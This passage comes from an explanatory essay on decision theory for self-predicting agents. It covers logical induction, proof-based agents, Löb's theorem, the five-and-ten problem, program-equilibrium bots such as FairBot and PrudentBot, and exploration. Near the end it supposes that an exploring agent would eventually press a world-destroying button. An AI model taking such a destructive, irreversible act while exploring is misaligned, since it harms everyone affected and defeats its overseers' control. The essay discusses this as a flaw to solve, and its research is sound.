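The $100 is worth $99 more than the $1, so Eve turns it down when this probability is above about 0.099, which happens when *c* is below about nine in a million. If she has any real doubt about which amount she will take, she takes the $100. Unfortunately, an agent that is good at predicting itself will have very little doubt. If Eve starts out almost certain that she will take the $1, she takes it, and her prediction is correct. If she starts out almost certain that she will take the $100, her prediction is also correct, and she gets $99 more.

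If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, its probabilities conditional on each action are defined, but not necessarily sensible. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that always takes the left path because it would go right only if its circuits were damaged, and damage would have many other bad consequences. An agent should rarely assume hardware failure when it considers the alternative.

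Some evidential decision theorists have tried to constrain the agent's forecasts instead. Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only acts it would still endorse after learning that it will choose them, and Eells proposed a related defence based on self-knowledge. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, both proposals can be seen as ways of pushing Eve's probability of one-boxing to zero. She then has a definite forecast and takes both boxes because she can't consider anything else.

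Carl and Fiona don't have this problem, because they set a variable by intervention and can do so even when they are sure of its value. Fiona's confidence about what she will do doesn't affect how she compares her options. In the scenario where she takes both boxes, the prediction changes too, and the opaque box is probably empty. This answers a common objection to FDT, that Fiona should change her mind and take both boxes when she is nearly certain that she will take only the opaque box and that it is full.

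### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

Some philosophers think the mistake is giving Eve any probabilities for her own acts. Spohn held that an adequate decision theory should contain no such probabilities, since an agent chooses between acts by how desirable they are, not by how likely it is to perform them. Isaac Levi, who discussed the question in *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice* (1993), summarized the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction." To deliberate, an agent must regard each of its options as open. If it knows its own values and is sure that it will choose rationally, it can work out what it will choose. It then regards the other options as closed and has nothing left to deliberate about.

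A further argument concerns bets. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee and has no strong preference. She should be willing to pay nearly $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if she drinks tea, since she can buy the ticket and then drink tea. But she should be willing to pay as much for the same kind of ticket on coffee. If the price she would pay measures her probability, then tea and coffee are both almost certain, which makes no sense. On this argument, she has no probabilities for what she will drink.

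Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the whole position and answers the main arguments for it. The tickets change the situation they were meant to measure, because they give the woman a financial reason to drink tea that she didn't have before her friend spoke. Even if the tickets can't measure her probabilities, that doesn't show that she has none. A person who has ordered coffee on nineteen of her last twenty visits can surely think, while still looking at the menu, that she will probably order it again.

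Levi's argument about open options is more serious, but it applies mainly to certainty. An agent that gives an option a 10% chance still regards it as possible. Certainty causes trouble, as Eve found, but that is a reason to keep an agent's forecasts away from 0 and 1, not to abolish them.

Predictors and twins make it harder still to do without such forecasts. Let *b* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, and *c* its probability that it will take one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, then

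b = 0.99 × c + 0.01 × (1 − c)

so c = (b − 0.01) / 0.98. An agent that thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty is committed to an even chance of taking one box. With an exact twin the link is even tighter, since any probability for the twin's cooperating is also a probability for the agent's own. Levi and Spohn can avoid this by denying that a deliberating agent has any unconditional probability for the full box or for the twin's choice. It would have only a probability given one act and a probability given the other.

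That position is coherent, and it removes the division by zero if the conditional probabilities are basic rather than ratios of other probabilities. But these conditional probabilities are the *p* and *q* the agent was looking for. If they are basic, the agent can't calculate them from its other beliefs and needs another way to find them.

### A market in logical sentences

Logical induction, introduced by Garrabrant and colleagues, is the best-developed general method for assigning probabilities to logical facts. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day. Some of those sentences have the form "this program returns that output on this input", so the inductor also assigns probabilities to what the agent's own program will output.

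The definition compares probabilities to prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a price of 30 cents on day *n* stands for a probability of 30% on that day. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day *n*, for instance, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. A theorem's price is supposed to become high well before the process publishes it.

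Traders are programs that read the history of prices and place orders. A trader's running time on day *n* may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this condition more loosely, saying that no efficient strategy with finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits.

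Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the theorem, the trader could in principle lose what it has spent, but this is a fixed sum. From then on it makes 50 cents a day without risk, so the market is not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the process will publish "φ or ψ" but never φ or ψ alone. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the theorem appears, every remaining truth assignment makes those shares worth at least $10. The trader doesn't need to estimate how likely φ is, only to check that the two prices add up to less than $1.

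An ordinary Dutch book argument requires that no possible bookmaker can exploit the agent, which only an omniscient agent can achieve. This criterion considers only efficient bookmakers, and a computable algorithm can meet it. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each one budgets, and merges them into one large trader. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so the trader's total gain never exceeds $1. Such prices exist because each trader's trades must vary continuously with prices. If a trader would buy at one price and sell at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

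### What logical inductors achieve

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one criterion. For example, prices converge, because if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 cents and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability, with every theorem priced at 1 and every contradiction at 0.

A logical inductor also learns patterns before deduction confirms them, which is more useful to an agent short of time. Suppose a very slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, so the deductive process can check each case only by running the program. For large enough *n*, the market gives a probability close to 1 by day *n* to the claim that the program returns one of these values on input *n*, however long that run would take. If a series of claims has no pattern that an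 efficient trader could use, the prices settle on the frequency with which the claims are true. For example, if the far-off digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the claim that a particular one is a 7 gets a probability of about 10%.

By the calibration result, if the market assigns probabilities near 80% to infinitely many sentences, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The convergence condition matters for agents with copies. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where all the sentences in a cluster are true or false together, depending on a digit of π that nobody can predict. A reasoner should give each sentence 50%, but its record will still look badly calibrated for long stretches, because a whole cluster can come out true at once. Forecasts about a large population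 of identical programs would behave in the same way, because a thousand copies that all defect are a single outcome counted a thousand times.

Logical inductors can also handle sentences about their own prices. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its price on day *n* is below 80 cents. Traders should buy if the price is below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that over a sequence of such sentences, the day-*n* price converges to 80 cents. It gets so close that no efficient trader can tell whether it will fall below 80 cents.

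Carl's trouble in Damascus has the same form. Assuming he flees in the case of a tie, he stays if and only if his probability of staying is below 0.5005. If he met Death every day and took his forecast from a logical inductor, the forecast would converge to 0.5005, the same probability that Joyce's procedure reaches. So an agent facing a self-refuting choice can still have a forecast, but the forecast sits at the threshold between the two actions, and Carl's other problems remain.

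### What the criterion leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their algorithm for practical use. They describe its running time as abysmal, and the algorithm has no method for selecting which sentences are worth evaluating. An agent facing a choice would have to wait while the algorithm assigned probabilities to many sentences unrelated to the choice.

The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and there is no computable bound on how long that is. If someone replaces a logical inductor's prices with nonsense on any finite number of days, the result still satisfies the criterion, so the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any given day. An agent facing its first predictor therefore can't rely on the criterion to ensure that its probabilities that day are sensible, although it might reasonably hope that an algorithm with good long-run behaviour has already learned something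 useful.

Neither of these limits would matter so much if the criterion at least fixed the right conditional probabilities eventually. It doesn't do so for acts that the agent never takes. Let A be the sentence "the agent's function returns 'two-box'", and let F be "the predictor's program forecasts two-boxing". An evidential agent wants

P(F | A) = P(A and F) / P(A)

Suppose that the agent always takes one box and faces the problem again every day, with a new version of each sentence. The price of A then falls towards zero. Once it reaches 0.001, a price of 0.0009 for "A and F" gives a conditional probability of 0.9, and the agent thinks that two-boxing would be predicted. A price of 0.0001 gives 0.1, and the agent thinks that the predictor would fail to predict two-boxing. A difference of less than a tenth of a cent in the price of "A and F" is therefore enough to reverse the recommended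 act.

Traders can't correct the ratio either. A trader that thinks the conditional probability *r* is too low can buy one share of "A and F" and sell *r* shares of A, which costs nothing overall. If the agent two-boxes, the trader wins or loses depending on what the predictor forecast. If the agent one-boxes, all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. As long as the agent keeps one-boxing, no trader can make a growing profit from the mistake, so the mistake can persist without violating the criterion.

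Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the original axioms with that sentence added. This is useful when the sentence is consistent with the axioms, but it doesn't help here, because running the agent's function refutes A. After that, no assignment of truth values is consistent with both A and the published theorems. There is then no way to value a trader's holdings, so no trader counts as exploiting the market, and any prices satisfy the criterion. If the price of A reaches exactly zero, their definition sets every probability conditional on A to 1, including both the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the probability that it forecasts one-boxing.

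Garrabrant and colleagues count sensible answers to counterpossible questions as a mark of good reasoning about logic, but they say it is unclear whether their algorithm gives them. Decision rules built on logical inductors have to supply a way to answer such questions sensibly.

Taking the neglected act occasionally would give the traders something to bet on, but their prices could still mislead the agent if it took the act only when it had a special reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares consider someone who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a man offering $1,000 for $1 bills. Traders who had seen only occasions like that would put a high value on picking up the $1, and their prices would be well calibrated. An agent that followed those prices when there was no such offer would end up $99 worse off.

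## First approach: prove what follows from each output

An agent that knows its own code and the code of its environment may be able to work out what depends on its decision. It can look for proofs of sentences of the form "if I output *a*, the utility is *u*", and take the act with the highest utility it can prove. If a copy or a predictor affects the outcome, the proofs have to account for it, so the agent derives the dependence instead of assuming it.

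Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, treats Newcomb's problem this way. His world is a program U that calls the agent's program A, and the agent can read the source code of both. U has two steps:

1. If A() = "one-box", put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise leave it empty.
2. If A() = "one-box", return what is in the opaque box. Otherwise return that plus $1,000.

Step 1 is the predictor, who runs a perfect copy of the agent, and step 2 is the agent's own choice. If A() = "one-box", step 1 fills the box and step 2 returns $1,000,000. If A() = "two-box", step 1 leaves the box empty and step 2 returns $1,000. The agent can therefore prove both

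A() = "one-box" → U() = 1,000,000

A() = "two-box" → U() = 1,000

and it takes one box. Both proofs use only the code of U, so the agent doesn't have to work out what A will return.

The method also gives the right answer for the predictor who bases her prediction on eye colour. In her program, step 1 leaves the box empty if the agent has blue eyes, and doesn't mention A. A blue-eyed agent can prove that one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000, so it takes both boxes. The proofs differ between the two predictors because their code differs, even if they are equally reliable.

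Soares and Fallenstein see another advantage in that the agent never has to locate itself in its environment. Suppose the predictor runs a version of A in another programming language, with the variables renamed and the steps rearranged. If the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the two programs always return the same output, the proof about one-boxing still works. This partly answers their own objection to logical graphs, that nobody knew how an agent should recognise a disguised copy of itself.

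The best argument for the approach is that it divides the problem into two more familiar ones: finding out what code a predictor runs, and working out what follows from that code. The first is an ordinary empirical question, which the agent can investigate by looking at the predictor's computer, and the second is a question of logic. On this view, there is no third kind of fact, a logical arrow, for the agent to discover.

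### Löb's theorem

This approach can fail because, in formal logic, "X → Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if the agent doesn't take an act, every sentence of the form "the agent takes the act → Y" is true, however absurd. An agent that finds one of the absurd sentences first may act on it. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows how this can happen even in a very simple choice.

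Löb's theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express claims about what a program returns and about what Peano Arithmetic itself can prove. The notation □P means "there is a proof of P", so □P → P means that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P, even though one might expect it to prove □P → P for every sentence P.

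Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is false, though nobody knows it. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, which is false. A trustworthy system therefore can't prove that its own proofs are reliable on questions it hasn't settled.

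The reason is a self-referential sentence ψ, defined as "if ψ has a proof, then P". Suppose ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "ψ has a proof". Combining this with ψ, it can prove P. So P has a proof, and if the system accepts □P → P, it concludes that P is true. The system has now shown that if ψ has a proof, then P. This is ψ itself, so the system has proved ψ, and P follows.

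### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* applies the theorem to an agent that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The universe program returns the value of whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches through a very large number of proofs. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to one payoff and taking the $10 leads to a lower one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Since the $10 is worth more, one would expect the agent to take it.

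Let P be the sentence

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)

and suppose that P has a proof that the agent will reach. The agent then takes the $5, and the universe returns 5, so it is true that taking the $5 leads to $5. The agent doesn't take the $10, so it is also true, vacuously, that taking the $10 leads to nothing. P is therefore true.

The agent can read the two programs, so it can follow this argument and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, and once it finds that proof it takes the $5.

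*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that the $10 is worth nothing, and that claim is true only because the agent rejects the $10. P is true and the proof is valid, so thinking for longer won't help the agent find an error.

The example may look rigged, because this agent takes the $5 only when it finds a proof and takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about the payoffs and take whichever bill the proof showed to be worth more. If it checks short proofs first, it finds the proof that each bill is worth its face value and takes the $10. But this works only if that proof is shorter than the spurious one. If the universe program is equivalent but much harder to follow, the correct proof gets longer, while a spurious proof can avoid the complicated part and stay short.

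Checking that a proof is valid does not fully protect the agent either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside. If the proof validly shows that some act is best, the agent takes that act. Otherwise, it works out what to do itself. A malicious supplier can give this agent a proof that is valid but spurious.

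In the discussion under Slepnev's essay, one reader suggested ignoring a conditional if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Another replied that someone could tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the agent would then fall into the same kind of trap.

Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can apply the same spurious reasoning to that case. One of Slepnev's readers proposed giving every agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no act would be impossible. In Newcomb's problem this works if the agent and the predictor's copy always act at random together. But if they do so independently, the copy almost certainly gives its usual output when the agent acts at random, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better, just as it does to a causal decision theorist. To get the right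 answer, somebody has to specify which programs share their randomness, which amounts to telling the agent where its copies are.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev's remedy is to make the agent defy any proof about what it won't do. Let S be the formal system in which the agent looks for proofs. His agent follows three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act.
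2. Otherwise, for each act *a*, find a utility *u* such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. If there is no such *u* for some act, give up.
3. Take the act with the highest utility found.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe". If there are only two acts, the agent does the opposite of whatever it proves it will do. If S proved that the agent won't take some act, the agent would take it, and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it never proves that the agent won't take a given act.

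This blocks the argument in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose again that S proves P. Then S proves that taking the $10 bill gets the agent nothing, and from the universe program it also proves that taking the bill gets the agent $10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the bill, so S proves that the agent won't take it. By step 1, the agent then takes it and gets $10, which makes P false. The agent can no longer show that P is true if S proves it, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning rules out every payoff except the two correct ones, and the agent one-boxes.

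Soares and Fallenstein present a version without an explicit rule of this kind. It goes through possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an act that provably leads to each. If Peano Arithmetic proved that the agent would not take some act, it would also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, because a false statement implies anything. The agent would then take that act, or another that provably leads to the best outcome. They credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing that the algorithm therefore gets the best outcome that it can prove some act leads to.

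The guarantee holds only when an agent evaluates its own acts. Soares and Fallenstein ask what the algorithm would recommend to a program that always returns "Low", when "High" would give the best outcome and "Medium" the next best. The algorithm can prove that the program doesn't return "Medium", so it can also prove that if the program returns "Medium", the best outcome follows. If it considers "Medium" before "High", it therefore recommends "Medium". A general account of what would happen if a program returned something else should avoid this error.

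### What the repair costs

The most obvious drawback is that no computer can run Slepnev's agent. To get past step 1, the agent has to know that no proof, however long, rules out any of its possible acts. Slepnev therefore gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best decision, not to build a practical algorithm. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how to translate such agents into formulas of provability logic, which deals with statements about what can be proved. In principle, an ordinary program can then work out what the agent would do in a simple world, even though it can't run the agent.

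An agent without an oracle could search for proofs up to some maximum length. It would have to allow longer proofs in step 1 than in step 2, since a proof that it won't take the $10 may be slightly longer than the spurious proof it follows from. This rules out the spurious proofs, but the genuine ones also have to fit within the limit. Slepnev objects that the limit is arbitrary and that the agent can't derive it from the universe program.

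The agent also becomes unpredictable to anyone who reasons in S. If S proved that the agent one-boxes, the agent would two-box, so a sound S contains no proof that it one-boxes. A different predictor might fill the opaque box only if she finds a proof in S that the agent will one-box. She would find none, so the box would be empty whatever the agent did. Someone who assumes that S is sound can follow Slepnev's argument and see that his agent one-boxes in the original problem, but S can't prove its own soundness. The agent avoids spurious proofs by making its choice unprovable in S, but in some problems it would do better if others could prove what it will do.

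The chicken rule can even mislead the agent about an act's consequences. Suppose the $10 bill becomes worthless if there is a proof in S that the agent won't take it. No such proof exists, so the agent should take the $10. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, there is a proof that it won't". If Q has a proof, the agent can prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. It then prefers the $5 and takes the $10 only if the chicken rule forces it to. Q is true whichever bill it takes. By Löb's theorem, Q therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5. It has concluded that it would take the $10 only under the chicken rule, much as Eve concluded that she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray struck her.

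### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play the game once after reading each other's source code. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Earlier work had produced a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and the program never cooperates with a defector. But it defects against a version of itself with one extra comment. A more flexible program might simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

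Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome between two FairBots is less obvious, because each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates.

Suppose two programmers write FairBots in different languages. Let X be "the first cooperates with the second" and Y be "the second cooperates with the first". From the two programs' code, Peano Arithmetic proves

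□Y → X and □X → Y

If "X and Y" has a proof, then so do X and Y separately, so both programs cooperate. Peano Arithmetic thus proves □(X and Y) → (X and Y), and by Löb's theorem it proves "X and Y". Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the original result to Slepnev. They add that the two programs can use different formal systems, provided the systems share enough for the argument to work.

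Neither FairBot causes the other's choice, and neither starts with the information that the other is a copy. This is the clearest case of programs discovering a logical dependence for themselves and benefiting from it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents the same pair as a Nash equilibrium between programs, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other keeps FairBot.

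One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It looks for the second proof in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic alone can't rule out such a proof. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against CooperateBot.

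The check against DefectBot is a crude test of dependence. An opponent that cooperates even with DefectBot probably isn't responding to what PrudentBot does, so PrudentBot loses nothing by defecting. The test fails with TrollBot, an opponent Barasz and colleagues describe. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot does worse against it because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. More generally, for any two programs of this logical type that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no program does best against all opponents.

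The programmers' choice of rule also determines which outcome Löb's theorem produces. Consider a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. When two of these programs play each other, the same argument shows that both defect. Barasz and colleagues note that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent for two FairBots, and that FairBot's rule breaks the tie by making it cooperate if it finds a proof. FairBot's programmers compared the consequences of cooperating and defecting when they chose the rule, but FairBot itself doesn't compare them. So the result shows that programs can detect dependence by proof, but it doesn't show that an agent weighing its options can avoid spurious proofs.

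### Agents with a limited search

Barasz and colleagues prove their theorems about logical formulas, which can refer to proofs of any length. Critch showed that ordinary programs that search only proofs of up to *k* characters still cooperate with each other. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do. Some expected both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Those who guessed cooperation gave invalid reasons, for instance that the programs would cooperate because it was better for them.

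Let p(k) be the sentence "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". A FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k) within its limit, so the system can prove, for every *k*, that if p(k) has a proof of at most *k* characters then p(k) is true. By Critch's version of Löb's theorem, p(k) then holds for every *k* above some threshold, though the theorem doesn't specify how large the threshold is. Löb's original argument has to fit inside the limit, and for large *k* it does, because the proofs it needs grow much more slowly than *k*. Writing the number *k*, for example, takes only about log *k* digits.

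Critch extends this to any two programs, however differently written, that each cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. Each program's limit on proof length must be higher when its opponent's code is longer. With an efficient proof encoding, it is enough for the limit to grow somewhat faster than the length of that code.

He also uses the result against causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. What one prints can't affect what the other prints, so a causal decision theorist would say either program would have done better to print "defect". But no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it, so that better outcome was never available. A causal decision theorist could reply that this is a reason to submit FairBot, not a reason to cooperate once the game has begun,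 just as in Newcomb's problem there is a reason to become disposed to one-box beforehand, but not to one-box once the boxes are filled.

### Beyond small programs

Few agents have the source code of their environment. If an agent is unsure whether a predictor runs a copy of it or predicts from its eye colour, it has to assign probabilities to the two corresponding universe programs before any proof is useful. Inspecting the predictor's computer may show which program is right, but often the predictor will be a person, or a program whose code is secret. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their set-up, and they claim only to have shown that this kind of reasoning is possible, not that it is practical.

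The searches are also enormous. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 characters, so a program can't find long proofs by trying every string. Good theorem provers do far better, but the proof the agent needs may not exist. Soares and Fallenstein point out that Peano Arithmetic may be too weak to settle what happens when other agents in the environment are themselves searching for proofs about the agent's choice. People discussing Slepnev's essay also reported little progress on games between different algorithms, and none on games with unequal payoffs.

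Partial dependence is a more basic difficulty. If the universe program represents the earlier opponent, which matches the agent's choice 80% of the time, as a call to A followed by a weighted coin, and returns the expected payoff, the agent can prove what each act is worth, and it cooperates. But most imperfect copies don't contain the original. The opponent might instead be a separately written program B that has usually agreed with A in the past. If the agent can prove that B cooperates this time, it can prove that cooperating yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,001,000, so it defects. If it can't prove anything about B, it has no proven payoff for either act. The past agreement between the two programs doesn't affect its choice in either case.

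Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a similar blind spot costs the agent money. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor writes 9, expecting it to write 1. The agent simulates her perfectly, proves that she writes 9, and writes 1. Her choice depended on a belief about how such agents reason, but she didn't run the agent's program to make it, so the agent treats the 9 as fixed.

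To use evidence of partial agreement, the agent needs probabilities for what B will do given each of its own outputs. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to unproved sentences, but the agent then has to condition on outputs it won't produce. Replacing proofs with probabilities also doesn't automatically avoid the difficulty Löb's theorem creates, since a similar argument misleads such agents in a problem called Troll Bridge.

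## Second approach: condition on one's own output

An agent that searches for proofs can't make use of the fact that another program has agreed with it 80% of the time. An agent with probabilities for logical facts can. Let A be the agent's program and B an opponent that someone else wrote. Going by their record, the agent might give probability 0.4 to both programs cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.1 to each of the two mismatches. Then

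P(B cooperates | A cooperates) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

P(B cooperates | A defects) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

These are *p* and *q*. With the standard payoffs, a gap of 0.6 is far more than the agent needs, so it cooperates without having to decide whether B counts as a copy.

The same method handles the predictor who bases her prediction on eye colour. A blue-eyed agent that knows her method is already certain that she has predicted two-boxing, and conditioning on its own output doesn't change that, so it takes both boxes. If an agent had reasonable probabilities for all the relevant logical facts, including its own output, logical dependence would just be conditional probability. The agent wouldn't need a graph or a separate way to discover dependence.

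Yudkowsky and Soares describe this version of FDT in a footnote. The agent picks the act *a* that maximises

E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)

which is equation (4) without the graph, and with ordinary conditioning in place of "do". They don't adopt it, because they had no formal definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false logical sentence. A logical inductor supplies part of what was missing. While the agent is still deliberating, nobody has refuted either "the function returns 'one-box'" or "the function returns 'two-box'". If both have positive prices, both conditional probabilities exist.

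*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) gives another reason to condition. It claims that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose expectations about what would happen if it took an act differ from its expectations given that it takes the act. This could happen to an agent that follows CDT in Newcomb's problem and is unsure what it will do. The agent thinks the opaque box would have a 50% chance of being full if it took both boxes, but a 1% chance given that it does take both. A bookmaker deals in tickets that pay $1 if the box is full and are void, with a refund, unless the agent takes both boxes. Before choosing, the agent uses its conditional probability and sells him a ticket for 2 cents. When it comes to choose, he offers to sell it the same kind of ticket for 40 cents if it takes both boxes. It accepts, because it now uses its causal estimate, which values the ticket at 50 cents.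 If it takes both boxes, it loses 38 cents whatever the box contains, and if it takes one, it breaks even.

This catches only an agent that is unsure of its choice. A causal agent that is certain it will two-box also thinks the box is almost certainly empty, so its two figures for two-boxing agree.

### A decision rule built on market prices

Suppose that an agent takes its probabilities from a logical inductor, the kind of market Garrabrant and colleagues describe, and faces a fresh version of its problem each day. Let U be the day's payoff and ε a small number such as 0.01. The agent follows three steps:

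1. If the price of "the agent takes *a* today" is below ε for some act *a*, take that act.
2. Otherwise, work out the expected payoff given each act. To do this, multiply each possible payoff *u* by P(U = u and the agent takes a) / P(the agent takes a), and add up the products.
3. Take the act with the highest expected payoff.

Without the exploration in step 1, prices conditional on an act the agent never takes can stay wrong forever, even in the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the $10 would be worthless, the agent takes the $5, which voids the bets, so the trader can repeat them every day.

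*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) observes that this trap is extremely unstable, because the agent's estimates become perfect as soon as it gives the $10 any probability at all. Exploration exploits this. If the price of "the agent takes the $10" falls below ε, the agent takes the $10, and the trader who bet against it loses money. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 on all but a fraction of about ε of days.

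An agent that can prove what each bill is worth doesn't need to explore, as long as its prices are consistent with the proof. Exploration is for when the agent has no such proof and has to generalise from experience.

With ε at 0.01, an agent that makes a thousand decisions a day will take about ten acts a day that it thinks are bad. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which such an agent would eventually press. An agent could instead experiment only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, but then it might never try an act it wrongly believes is disastrous.

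### What an agent learns by acting at random

Exploration can also mislead an agent about the effects of its deliberate choices. If the agent takes an act only when it explores, it learns only what happens when it takes that act at random. A predictor may respond quite differently when the agent takes the same act on purpose.

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day against a predictor who never misjudges its deliberate choices. A habitual one-boxer receives $1,000,000 and a habitual two-boxer receives $1,000. On the rare days when either agent explores, its payoff depends on how the predictor treats exploration.

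| Predictor's method | One-boxer explores two-boxing | Two-boxer explores one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the deliberate choice and can't foresee exploration | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Recognises exploration and leaves the opaque box empty | $1,000 | $0 |
| Forecasts the act itself, whether deliberate or explored | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor can't foresee exploration, every agent ends up two-boxing. A one-boxer that explores two-boxing gets $1,000 more, so it switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets nothing when it explores one-boxing and never switches back.

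If the predictor recognises exploration, the outcome depends on where the agent starts. A one-boxer sees no reason to change and keeps receiving the million. A two-boxer accurately records that one-boxing paid nothing every time it tried it, but it would receive a million if it one-boxed deliberately. Both agents get useful evidence only if the predictor foresees the explored act itself.

The rule makes exploration unpredictable to the agent's own inductor, so any predictor with the same information and computing power can't foresee it either. Suppose the agent receives the bill it picks up, plus $100 multiplied by its own inductor's probability that it will take the $5. With ε at 0.01, an agent that usually takes the $5 receives about $104, and about $109 when it explores the $10. An agent that usually takes the $10 receives about $11, and about $6 when it explores the $5. The $10 bill looks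 $5 better in both cases, so the agent settles on it and collects $11 a day instead of $104.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent cooperates with an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Conditioning was supposed to handle this kind of partial dependence. But when the agent explores defection, the opponent doesn't predict it and cooperates, so defection pays $1,001,000. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with $1,000.

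According to *Predictable Exploration*, the problem is that the agent learns what follows from acting unpredictably when it needs to know what follows from acting predictably. A reader commenting on it adds that exploration cuts every logical link it can, then treats whatever still correlates with the act as an effect of the act. Some of the links it cuts are worth keeping, such as a short line of reasoning that lets a partner foresee cooperation.

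### The bridge and the troll

Exploration at least keeps the agent from settling on false beliefs about simple choices like the two bills. *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where an agent that conditions on its own act becomes certain of something absurd, no matter how it explores.

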